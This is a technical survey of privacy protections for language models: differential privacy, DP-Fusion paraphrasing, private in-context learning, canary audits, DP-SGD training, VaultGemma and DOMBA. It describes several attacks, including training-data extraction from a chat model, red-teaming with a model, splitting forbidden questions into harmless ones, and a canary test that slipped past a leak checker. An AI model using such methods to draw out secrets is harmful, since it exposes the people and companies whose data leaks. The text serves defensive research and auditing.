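Non-interference forbids the secret from affecting anything an outsider sees, which is too strict when a task needs the secret to have some effect. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about people, allows a small effect and sets a numerical limit on it. The guarantee comes from randomness that ordinary software adds, so it covers every way an answer could depend on the secret, including suppression, even if no one understands the model.

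### The guarantee and what it does to beliefs

A system is ε-differentially private for a secret if, for every prompt p, every output r and any two values s and s′ of the secret,

P(r | p, s) ≤ e^ε × P(r | p, s′)

When ε is 0, each reply is equally likely under every value of the secret, which is non-interference. When ε is 1, a reply can be at most about 2.7 times as likely under one value as under another.

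Bayes' rule turns this into a limit on what an adversary can come to believe:

P(s | r) / P(s′ | r) = [P(s) / P(s′)] × [P(r | p, s) / P(r | p, s′)] ≤ e^ε × P(s) / P(s′)

The reply can multiply the odds of one value of the secret against another by at most e^ε. A supplier who puts the chance of a cash shortage at 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9. With ε = 1, the reply can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 9, a probability of 23%.

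Suppose software chooses between two opening sentences for the manufacturer's emails. It uses the first with probability 73% when the company is short of cash and 27% when it isn't. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 2.7 for either sentence, so this choice is differentially private with ε = 1. A supplier who reads the first sentence has a reason to suspect a shortage, but would probably still be wrong to conclude that there is one.

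The table gives the limits for several values of ε. The largest possible advantage is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

| Total ε | Belief in a cash shortage (10% before) | Best guess at the reserve price (6% before) | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 23% | 15% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 86% | 78% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.93% | 0.9999 |

These limits hold for each reply, whereas the bound from counting outputs is an average over replies. They also protect yes-or-no secrets, which counting outputs can't do.

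A language model isn't differentially private just because it picks its words at random. A word may be common under one reserve price and almost impossible under another, and nobody knows how large the ratio between those two probabilities can get across all prompts. A sampling cut-off can make the ratio infinite by setting one of the probabilities to zero. The software has to change the model's probabilities so that the ratio stays within the limit.

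### How ε adds up over many answers

If the software draws fresh random numbers for each reply, the ratios for separate replies multiply, so the values of ε add, a property called composition. This holds even if the supplier chooses each question after reading the earlier replies, because the limit applies to every prompt.

After ten emails with ε = 1 each, the total ε is 10. A supplier who receives the first opening sentence all ten times can go from a 10% belief in a cash shortage to more than 99.9%. That run is unlikely. When the company is short of cash, seven emails with the first sentence and three with the second would be more typical. The three emails with the second sentence cancel three of the others, which leaves a ratio of e⁴ and raises the supplier's belief to 86%.

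Because long runs in one direction are rare, the total grows more slowly if the guarantee allows for a small exception. This weaker version adds a number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, applied to any set of outputs. Roughly, δ is the probability that the limit on the ratio fails. For k answers with ε₀ each, a standard result gives a total of

ε = k ε₀ (e^ε₀ − 1) + ε₀ √(2k ln(1/δ))

For 1,000 answers with ε₀ = 0.01, simple addition gives 10, while this formula gives 1.6 with δ = 0.00001.

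The manufacturer's claim covers 20 emails and limits the advantage for the cash shortage to 0.05. That requires a total ε of 0.1, or 0.005 per email, and the formula doesn't help with so few answers. If each email has 300 tokens and every token gets an equal share, the secret must change the probability of any token by less than 0.002%. An assistant under that limit would write almost exactly as if it had never seen the secret, so the company might as well withhold it. The limit of 1 in 8 for the reserve price is looser and allows a total ε of 0.76.

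### Rewriting a document with marked secrets

*DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to each token that a model writes. Its main use is paraphrasing a confidential document so that readers can't work out the names, dates and other details in it.

1. A person or program marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and reference numbers. The remaining text counts as public.
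2. The software makes a public version of the document, in which placeholders cover all the marked tokens. It also makes one version for each group, which reveals only that group.
3. The model calculates the probabilities of the next token from each version.
4. For each group, the software mixes the probabilities from that group's version with those from the public version. It gives the group's version the largest weight λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the public probabilities.
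5. The software averages the mixtures for all the groups, draws a token, adds it to the paraphrase and returns to step 3.

The distance in step 4 is the Rényi divergence of order 2. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is

D₂(P‖Q) = ln Σₓ P(x)² / Q(x)

The software calculates the divergence in both directions and uses the larger result. Since the divergence never falls as λ rises, the software can find the right weight by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

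Suppose a document has one group, and the next word must be "now" or "later". The public version gives each word a 50% chance, while the private version gives "later" a 90% chance. With a divergence limit of 0.1, the largest allowed weight on the private version is 0.39, which gives "later" a 65% chance. With a limit of 0.01, "later" has a 55% chance.

The divergences add up over the tokens. For a paraphrase of T tokens from a document with m groups, with a divergence limit of d per token, the total for each group is

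ε = T × ln[(m − 1)/m + e^(2d)/m] + ln(1/δ)

Thareja and colleagues report totals between 16 and 66. The formula gives a lower range, about 9 to 31, for eight groups, 900 tokens and their stated δ of 0.001, so the reported figures may reflect documents with fewer groups or other settings. Either way, the guarantee is weak, because even an ε of 9 allows a belief to rise from 10% to 99.9%. The formula's last term is 6.9, so no choice of d can bring ε below that. Part of the weakness comes from converting the Rényi limit into an ε. A higher Rényi order would reduce the last term but usually increase the first.

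### Comparison with redaction

The researchers tested DP-Fusion on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. A simulated attacker knew the model, the method and the whole document except one group of marked tokens. It had to pick that group's contents from five candidates, so blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table shows results for its strongest attack. Perplexity measures how poorly each method predicts the original document, so lower is better.

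| Method | Perplexity | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the full document | 1.03 | 63% |
| Paraphrase of the redacted document | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |
| DP-Prompt, two settings | 4.26 and 8.44 | 57% and 29% |
| DP-Decoding, two settings | 3.96 and 14.15 | 66% and 16% |

DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding are earlier methods that flatten the model's probabilities without using a public version. When they resisted the attack, the text they produced was often unreadable. At a similar attack success rate, DP-Fusion's perplexity was about one-sixth of DP-Prompt's.

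The comparison with redaction is less impressive. With three kinds of information in each of 100 documents, there were 300 attacks, so the differences between 26%, 28% and 29% could be luck. A language model used to judge which paraphrase kept more information chose DP-Fusion's loosest setting over redaction 56% of the time, and its strictest setting 45%. Thareja and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is modest and report a larger one on medical records, where more of the text is sensitive.

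Redaction also gives a stronger guarantee for the marked tokens, because a paraphrase written without them can't depend on them (ε = 0). DP-Fusion weakens that guarantee to keep slightly more of the original text. For example, one paraphrase at the loosest setting left out the applicant's name but still mentioned the Danish authorities.

DP-Fusion replaces each marked passage with one placeholder per token, so that all versions are equally long. The public version therefore reveals how long each secret is, and the limit on divergence from that version doesn't cover this possible leak. Using the same number of placeholders for every secret would fix the problem.

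For each token, DP-Fusion has to run the model once for the public version and once for each group, although these runs can happen in parallel. It also needs the token probabilities, so a company whose model provider returns only text can't use it.

### Hiding one example among many

Differential privacy works better when an answer draws on many people's data and the secret is what any one person contributed. For example, a company might give a model 20 past complaints, each labeled with the department that handled it, so that the model can sort new ones. This is in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its context. Each past complaint may contain a customer's private details, but how the model sorts new complaints shouldn't depend on any single example.

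Wu, Panda and colleagues proposed several methods in 2024 for protecting such examples. In one of them, software splits the 20 complaints into ten pairs and has the model sort the new complaint ten times, once with each pair. The software counts the votes for each department, adds random noise to each count and reports the department with the highest total. Replacing one customer's complaint can change only one of the ten votes, so moderate noise hides the change.

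Another of their methods is for longer answers, where votes would rarely agree. The software converts each of the ten answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and adds noise. It then compares the result with several texts the model wrote without seeing any examples and returns the closest one. The output can therefore never contain anything the model learned only from the examples. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *ContextLeak*, and the quality of the answers hardly improved as they loosened the privacy limit.

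Voting discards the model's confidence in each answer. To keep this information, *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once per example and, for each answer, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities from these runs. It limits how far one example can move any total, then draws an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be drawn. The table shows average accuracy on three text-classification tasks with ε = 4.

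| Method | 8 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy voting | 55% | 83% |
| Private PoEtry | 84% | 85% |
| Examples without privacy protection | 86% | 87% |

Without any examples, the model was right 68% of the time, so noisy voting with eight examples was worse than using none. The 30-percentage-point improvement that Romijnders and colleagues emphasise is for four examples. With 25 examples, enough votes agree that noise hardly lowers the accuracy of either method.

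The privacy limit in these tests is loose. An ε of 4 for one answer allows an adversary to go from 10% to 86% sure that a customer's complaint was among the examples, and ten answers could bring the total ε to 40. The tasks also required very short answers. The model chose among four to 14 categories, and in a mathematics test it gave only the first digit of the result. Writing a 300-token email would mean dividing the same ε among all 300 tokens.

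None of these methods suits the manufacturer's secrets. Noise can hide one customer among 25 because the other 24 still determine the answer. The reserve price is a single number, so any noise that hides it also makes it useless to the assistant.

### Testing the guarantee with planted examples

Comparing the upper bound from a differential privacy proof with the lower bound from a simulated attack can show whether the proof is loose, the attack is weak, or the software has a bug.

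Choi and colleagues plant a canary, a made-up secret that a tester can recognise. In each trial, they toss a coin to decide whether to replace one of the 20 examples with a canary, usually a string of 64 random characters. They then ask the model a question designed to make it answer differently if the canary is there, and guess from the output whether it was. Differential privacy implies that the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, and a similar rule applies to the correct and incorrect "no" answers. Ignoring δ, this gives

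ε ≥ max{ ln(TPR / FPR), ln[(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)] }

If the guesses detect 74% of canaries with a false-positive rate of 10%, ε is at least 2.0.

This test asks for much less information than most disclosure attacks. Choi and colleagues also tried it on systems whose only protection for the examples was instructions taken from winning entries in the SaTML contest, and on one where GPT-5 checked every answer for leaks. That check stopped a conventional attack that asked for all the examples, but it didn't stop the canary test, because an answer of "1" or "0" looks harmless even when it reveals whether the canary is present.

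Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *SnapAudit*, reduced the computation needed to run many trials. When a model always picks its most likely token, its votes hardly change from one run to the next, so nearly all the randomness comes from the noise. They therefore ran the model 10,000 times with the canary and 10,000 times without, then simulated 400,000 draws of noise. The next table compares the two sets of measurements. In both, the tester saw the noisy vote counts or averages, which an ordinary user wouldn't.

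| ε according to the proof | Voting, ContextLeak | Voting, SnapAudit | Averaged text, ContextLeak | Averaged text, SnapAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5–0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.9–1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 4 | 1.4–1.6 | 3.9 | 1.6–1.7 | 2.7–2.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 2.1–2.2 | 5.5–5.7 |

ContextLeak measured far less leakage from noisy voting than the proof allows. Choi and colleagues suggest that the proofs may be loose at high ε, because splitting the examples into groups seems to add some protection of its own. But their method couldn't have measured much more leakage. They fixed the false-positive rate at 10%, so the measured ε can't exceed 2.3 unless the test detects more than 91% of canaries. To measure an ε of 8, the test would have to detect 99.97%, which a few hundred trials can't establish.

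SnapAudit's figures show that the proof for noisy voting is nearly exact. Xia and colleagues avoided the problem at high ε by using the known shape of the noise to work out how well an adversary could do at other error rates. The two studies used different data and canaries, so the gap has more than one cause. Even so, ContextLeak's tests were right only about half the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the same model behind SnapAudit's results in the table. Choi and colleagues blame the failures on small models following instructions poorly, but a different attack recovered almost all the leakage that the proof allowed.

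The gap between the proof and the attack remains for the method that averages text. The proof assumes that one example could turn an answer into its exact opposite in meaning, at a distance of 2. The most different pair of texts that Xia and colleagues found had a distance of about 1.5. Their attack may therefore be weaker than the best possible attack, but nobody knows whether texts at a distance of 2 exist.

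If an attack extracts more information than the stated ε allows, the proof or the software contains an error. Xia and colleagues found two such errors in the original methods.

- Noisy voting used an old formula for the amount of noise that doesn't hold when ε is large. With a stated ε of 16, the attack measured 17.3. With a stated ε of 8, it measured 7.9, so a test at that level wouldn't have revealed the error.
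- The proof for averaged text assumed that changing one example moves the average by at most 1. With only one group of examples, the correct figure is 2. With a stated ε of 16, the attack measured as much as 25.2.

The researchers also planted a common programming mistake: passing the noise's variance to a function that expects its standard deviation. The attack measured 9.6, above the proof's limit of 8. When the standard deviation is above 1, the same mistake adds too much noise instead of too little, and an attack can't detect it as a privacy violation. A company should therefore test the software at the settings it will actually use.

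### Forbidden conclusions from permitted answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) addresses an adversary who splits a forbidden question into harmless ones and combines the answers. It mainly concerns dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training, but the same problem arises with secrets. A supplier who asks the manufacturer's assistant only about stock levels, delivery dates and payment terms could infer the cash shortage from the combined answers.

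They measure how much the replies strengthen the adversary's belief in forbidden answers. If A is the set of forbidden answers and h is everything the adversary has read, the impermissible information leakage is

Σₐ∈A P(a | h) log₂ [P(a | h) / P(a)]

Summing over all possible answers, not just those in A, and averaging over the replies would give the mutual information. The restriction to A matters when only some conclusions are harmful. Suppose the only forbidden answer is "the company is short of cash", which the supplier thinks is 10% likely. A reply that proves there is a shortage leaks 3.3 bits by either measure. A reply that proves there is no shortage leaks 0.15 bits if we sum over all answers, but no impermissible information. For the reserve price, every value is forbidden, so the two measures agree.

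An information censorship mechanism keeps the expected value of this leakage below a limit ε, whatever the adversary asks and for every prior belief on a specified list. Here ε is a number of bits and not the ε of differential privacy. One such mechanism is randomised response, which sends the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing question would leak L bits on average without protection, the mechanism sets

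t = ε / L, or 1 if that is smaller

Someone has to provide L, an upper bound on the unprotected model's leakage. For a single forbidden fact, a simple calculation gives a bound of 0.53 bits on the expected leakage, whatever the supplier believed beforehand. To guarantee a limit of 0.01 bits, the manufacturer's assistant could then send a real reply only about 2% of the time.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that if empty replies are worthless, the assistant keeps exactly the fraction t of its original usefulness on the questions where it applies the mechanism, for honest users and adversaries alike. A second theorem limits how much an honest user can learn under any information censorship mechanism. The limit is high only if the user's question has little to do with the forbidden one, or if the replies make an adversary more confident in a permitted answer. For example, a supplier can still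 ask about the size of a part, but may learn little about when the company will pay, because that answer bears on the shortage.

The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy because it limits only the average leakage. An assistant that asks to pay later in half of its emails when cash is short, and never otherwise, has an expected impermissible leakage of only 0.12 bits per email, even though each such request proves that cash is short. Differential privacy would rule this out for any ε, because the request is possible under only one value of the secret. Randomised response has the same weakness, because the replies it lets through are unchanged.

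Repeated questions also count toward the leakage limit. The expected leakage from k replies is at most kε plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if the replies are independent given the true answer to the forbidden question, but this independence would be hard to prove for a language model. Glukhov and colleagues support the mechanism with proofs but don't report testing it on a real model.

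### Facts that unmarked text implies

All these methods need someone to define what they protect. DP-Fusion protects only the tokens marked in its first step. Thareja and colleagues report that existing marking software misses 3.9% of private details. If that rate applied to the 4,773 details in their court documents, the software would miss about 186, or nearly two per document, and the model would treat them as public.

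Perfect marking wouldn't solve the problem, because the public text may imply the marked text. Human experts had marked the court documents, but the attacker still picked the right candidate from paraphrases of the redacted text 28% of the time, above the 20% expected from blind guessing. One paraphrase still mentioned Denmark, perhaps because other details made the country clear.

In private in-context learning, the guarantee covers a change to one example. If the same customer made three of the complaints, replacing that customer's data changes three examples, and the guarantee weakens from ε to 3ε. With ε = 1, an adversary's belief about that customer could then rise from 10% to as much as 69%, instead of at most 23%. A company can avoid this by grouping all of a customer's complaints into one example, if it can tell which ones belong together.

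Information censorship protects a list of forbidden questions and answers rather than marked tokens. It can cover a conclusion that follows from several harmless facts, but only if someone listed that conclusion and correctly estimated what adversaries might already believe.

The manufacturer's cash shortage would be particularly hard to mark. If the company marks only the bank balance, DP-Fusion's limit doesn't cover the overdue invoices and other documents that point to a shortage. If the company marks those too, the public version will contain little about payments, and under the ε of 0.1 that the claim requires, the private versions could add almost nothing back.

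## Secrets in the training data

The manufacturer could also train a model on its past emails, so that the assistant learns the company's products and style. Any secrets in those emails could then end up in the model's weights. Researchers have studied leaks from training data for longer than leaks from the context. They have attacked trained models and also proved limits on what those models can leak, so we can compare the attack results with the proven limits.

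### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage of its training data if some prompt makes it reproduce the passage. Extraction is an attack that finds such prompts. A tester who has the training data can give the model the start of a passage and see whether it writes the rest. Researchers call the passages it completes discoverable memorisation. An adversary usually doesn't have the data and has to find prompts that work without it. The passages an adversary can obtain this way are extractable memorisation.

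*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which one model attacked another to find such leaks. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher wrote 500,000 ordinary questions, and a chatbot built on the same model answered them. In 1,709 replies, at least 13 consecutive words matched the training data. In 821 of these, the matching words occurred only once in the data, so a passage doesn't have to be repeated to leak.

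Some of these replies were harmless quotations from famous people. But when Gopher generated another 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, the chatbot gave 479 numbers that were in its training data, including some personal mobile numbers. Perez and colleagues recommend the method for finding many failures, but not for showing that none remain.

### A chat model that looked safe

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that a reassuring test can be misleading. They first tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that OpenAI offered through ChatGPT, with the usual attack of the time, which gives a model random snippets of web text to continue. The model mostly replied like a chat assistant instead of continuing the snippets. Of the 50 million tokens it wrote, only 0.02% were in 50-token passages that also appeared in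 the researchers' nine-terabyte collection of web text, the lowest rate of any model they tested. The rate for a related OpenAI model without the chat training was 0.85%.

The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that made the chat model stop acting as an assistant and go back to continuing web text. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 of the outputs and found memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in 16.9%.

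These figures are lower bounds because OpenAI had not published its training data. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found copied text in 150 of them, while checking against their own collection had found only 70.

Chat training had made the model less likely to reproduce the passages, but it had not removed them. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already written every one in response to the attack. The related model completed 75%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that outsiders will find it hard to test a chat model's privacy without access to the model it was built from.

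The attack didn't work on any other deployed model the researchers tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. A tester who had tried thousands of other prompts could easily have missed the attack.

Prompting a model with the true start of each training passage doesn't find every passage that can be extracted, although researchers often treat the result as an upper bound. On GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data, the attack extracted 2,417 passages from a set that other researchers had already tested this way. The earlier test had missed 618 of them, about a quarter, possibly because it checked only the model's most likely continuation.

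In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) prompted successive versions of Google's open Gemma models with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages. Newer versions completed a smaller share of the passages from memory, but every version trained in the ordinary way reproduced some.

Data that a company adds to a model later can also leak. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 on internal Enron emails mixed with 3,000 made-up emails, each repeated ten times. Given the first 50 tokens of a made-up email, the model could often write the next ten. The researchers then had it write 100,000 new emails and trained a second model on those alone. The second model could also complete some of the original 3,000, so training data can leak even if only a model's output is published.

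### Deciding whether a record was used

In a membership inference attack, the adversary already has a record and wants to know whether the developer used it in training. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, confirming that a patient's record was used would reveal their diagnosis, even if the model never repeated any of the record.

In the strongest attacks, the adversary trains many reference models, about half of them with the record, and measures how well each one predicts it. The adversary then checks whether the target model behaves more like the models trained on the record or the ones trained without it. Weaker attacks skip the reference models to save money and often do no better than guessing. High success rates were reported for some of them, but the records not used in training were newer than the ones that were, so the attacks could have been detecting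 the date.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random record used in training higher than a random one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models saw each record once and the amount of data suited their size, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, and the largest model was among the hardest to attack. Repetition made attacks easier, with the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rising from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten.

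AUC is an average, so a value near 0.5 can hide a serious leak. If an attack identified 1% of the training records with certainty and guessed about the rest, its AUC would be only 0.505. A company that promises to protect each customer would need to know about that 1%.

Membership inference and extraction can also give different results for the same records. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack rated most likely to have been in the training data of the 140-million-parameter model. The attack was right about 713 of them, but none was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The models were small and were trained on each record only once, so this doesn't show that extraction is impractical in general. Cooper and colleagues reported extracting parts of copyrighted books from other open models.

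### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy can also limit what any attacker can learn about a training record. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each record, ordinary training calculates a gradient, which is a list of the weight changes that would improve the model's prediction of that record fastest. DP-SGD limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to their sum.

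1. The software draws a random batch, including each record with a small probability q.
2. It calculates the gradient g for each record x in the batch separately.
3. It clips the gradients, which means scaling down any that are longer than a limit C until their length is C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. It uses the result to update the weights, then returns to step 1.
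6. At the end, an accounting program combines the privacy losses from all the updates into a total ε and δ.

Steps 3 and 4 calculate

Σₓ gₓ / max(1, ‖gₓ‖ / C) + noise

where ‖gₓ‖ is the gradient's length. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. A record unlike the others, such as the only email containing a certain code, often has a long gradient, so clipping reduces its influence most.

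Random batches reduce the noise needed for a given ε, because most updates don't use a given record and the adversary doesn't know which ones do.

The guarantee covers the trained weights and all the model's later outputs, so it holds even if adversaries download the weights. It also doesn't weaken as they ask more questions, unlike a guarantee that comes from adding noise to each answer.

### VaultGemma

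Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, in 2025. Sinha and colleagues describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. A company that uses DP-SGD only when training an existing model on its own data protects only that data, and the model may already have memorised other people's details.

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the protected unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 updates, with batches averaging 518,000 sequences. If Google packed all 13 trillion tokens of its data into sequences, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch.

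The protection from an ε of 2 depends on the secret. Ignoring δ, an adversary who is initially 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure. For a random nine-digit number that appears in only one sequence, the chance of a correct guess can rise from one in a billion to at most about 7.5 in a billion. The limit is weaker for a yes-or-no fact. Google's guarantee compares a model trained on the sequence with one that wasn't, so comparing two versions of the sequence uses ε twice. An adversary who is 10% sure of the fact could then become 86% sure.

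The researchers also tested VaultGemma on about a million passages and found no memorisation. By itself, that result can't rule out a memorisation rate of about three in a million, or some 38,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion training sequences. The proof also covers the sequences they didn't test.

This protection made the model much less capable. Sinha and colleagues compare the protected model with the ordinary Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) adds a measure of how many factual claims in a model's writing are correct. The table gives scores in per cent.

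| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims when writing about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because Google trained VaultGemma with the older methods and data of Gemma 2. But one would expect a low trivia score from a method that limits what a model can learn from rare passages.

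### Auditing a trained model

A privacy audit attacks a model to measure how much its training leaked. The tester makes up a set of canaries and adds a random half of them to the training data. After training, the tester uses an attack to try to tell the two halves apart.

Mitchell and colleagues used 3,000 canaries in each half. They scored each canary by how much more probable it had become during training:

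score = log P(canary after training) − log P(canary before training)

The attack answers "planted" whenever the score is above a threshold. Suppose it flags 2,250 of the planted canaries and 750 of the others, for a true-positive rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. As in the ContextLeak tests of private prompts, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates gives a lower bound on ε:

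ε ≥ ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Both rates come from samples, so at 95% confidence the true rates could be as close as 73.4% and 26.6%, which reduces the lower bound on ε to 1.02. The audit would rule out a claimed ε of 0.5, but not one of 2 or 8.

This calculation treats the canaries as independent trials, although they all influenced the same model. Early audits avoided the problem by training hundreds or thousands of models, which would cost too much for a large model. *Are Normalizing Flows the Key to Unlocking the Exponential Mechanism?* (2023) describes a solution by Steinke and colleagues, who proved that the number of correct guesses about one trained model is enough to calculate a valid lower bound.

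The threshold also affects the result. An attack that flags 5% of the planted canaries and 0.1% of the others gives ε ≥ ln 50, or about 3.9, although its advantage is only 0.049. It finds few of the planted canaries, but it is nearly always right about the records it flags.

### When the audit falls far below the proof

Audits usually find much less leakage than the proofs allow. *UniAud* (2025) cites earlier audits of models with a proven ε of 4. Those audits measured an ε of about 1.3 when the attacker saw only the model's outputs and 2.2 when it could also see inside the model.

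Mitchell and colleagues found a far larger gap when they trained Gemma 3 1B on the Enron emails with DP-SGD and very little noise. They measure privacy with μ, which they calculate from the two rates:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Rates of 75% and 25% give μ = 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.35, which the researchers treat as the threshold for worrying leakage. The best canaries gave a μ above 1.35, while the proof guaranteed only that μ was at most about 13,000.

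Part of this gap comes from the proof. It assumes that a record could have been in every batch, whereas a typical record was in about five. If every record had been in exactly five batches, the proven limit would fall to 572. Proofs for DP-SGD also allow for an adversary who sees every update during training, while most real adversaries see only the final model.

This audit could not have produced a μ close to 572. With 3,000 canaries in each half, even an attack that identified every one would give a μ of only 7.17.

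A weak attack can also cause a gap. Mitchell and colleagues had a language model write canaries in the style of company emails, with settings that favoured unusual words. They compared these canaries with older kinds, including random tokens, real emails and templates filled with invented personal details. With the small amount of noise, every older kind gave a value below 1.35. A company that audited its model with any of the older kinds would have seen no sign that the training was unsafe. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports a similar effect for image models, where better canaries raised the measured ε severalfold at the looser privacy settings.

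Testers can check for a weak attack by running the same audit on a model trained without any privacy protection. If the attack finds little there either, a low result on the protected model is not evidence that the protection works. *UniAud* includes this comparison. Passing the check shows that the attack can detect some leaks, but a stronger attack might still detect more.

An audit can therefore refute a claimed ε, as Xia and colleagues did for private prompts, but can't establish one. Errors in the proof or the software are a risk in training too. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, warns that it is hard to implement differential privacy correctly in existing training programs and hard to check the implementation. A company needs the proof to support its claim and the audit to look for mistakes.

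### Secrets that many records share

DP-SGD protects one record at a time, but a secret may appear in many records. The limit then grows with each copy, as it does when one customer made several of the complaints in a prompt. Google's data for VaultGemma could include the same document up to seven times. Seven copies raise the limit from 2 to 14, which allows an adversary to become almost certain. A long document also raises the limit, even if it appears only once, because it fills several sequences.

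The secret won't necessarily leak in such cases, but the proof no longer rules it out. A tester can measure the effect of repetition by planting each canary several times, as Mitchell and colleagues did when they planted theirs 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. An audit that planted each canary once would provide little evidence about whether a secret in 30 emails could leak.

Adding enough noise to protect all of one person's records as a single unit wouldn't hide the manufacturer's cash shortage, because many employees might mention it in emails to one another. If 50 emails mentioned it, keeping the total ε at 0.1 would require an ε of 0.002 per email, and the model would learn almost nothing from any of them.

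*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) proposes another approach for organisations where each department may read only its own documents. Training a separate model for each department is the safest option, but it leaves each model with little data to learn from. DOMBA instead divides the departments into two groups and trains one model on each group's documents. To generate text, it combines the two models' probabilities for every token, favouring only tokens that are likely under both.

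Suppose the finance department's documents mention a takeover target called Osprey, and only the first model has seen them. After the words "we plan to buy", the first model might give "Osprey" a probability of 60% and the second 0.01%. Averaging the two would give 30%, which would reveal the name. DOMBA instead divides each probability by a typical value for that model, takes the smaller result for each token, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. To let finance staff still use their own documents, it gives them a version in which both models have trained on those documents.

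Segal and colleagues define a token's exposure as how much more likely DOMBA makes it than one of the two models does, relative to that model's typical probability. They prove that the exposure of any token is at most √M, where M is the geometric mean of the factor by which the two models differ across the vocabulary. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit.

DOMBA was tested on recipes, with each type of dish treated as a department, and on film reviews, with each film treated as a department. A simulated attacker had to tell restricted ingredients from other ingredients, or restricted actors' names from other actors' names. Lower perplexity means that the model is better at predicting text that staff are allowed to read.

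| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, reviews | Attacker's AUC, recipes | Attacker's AUC, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| A separate model for each department | 27.9 | 54.2 | Not tested | Not tested |

DOMBA predicted text almost as well as the unprotected model and leaked far less, though the attacker still did better than chance. The base model was from 2018 and had only 117 million parameters, so a current model might behave differently.

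The proven limit also weakens over longer phrases, because it applies to one token at a time. The highest exposure in the tests was 4.69. If ten tokens in a row reached that level, the phrase could become about five million times as likely, relative to typical phrases, as it was under the model that had never seen the secret. Because the limit depends on how much the two models' predictions differ, a company can't set it in advance the way it can choose an ε.

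Above all, the two groups of departments must not share secrets. DOMBA protects the name Osprey only if nobody in the other group wrote about it. The manufacturer's cash shortage would probably come up in emails from finance, purchasing and management, so all three would have to be in the same group. If even one late-payment notice in the other group pointed to the shortage, both models could learn it, and DOMBA would treat it as common knowledge.
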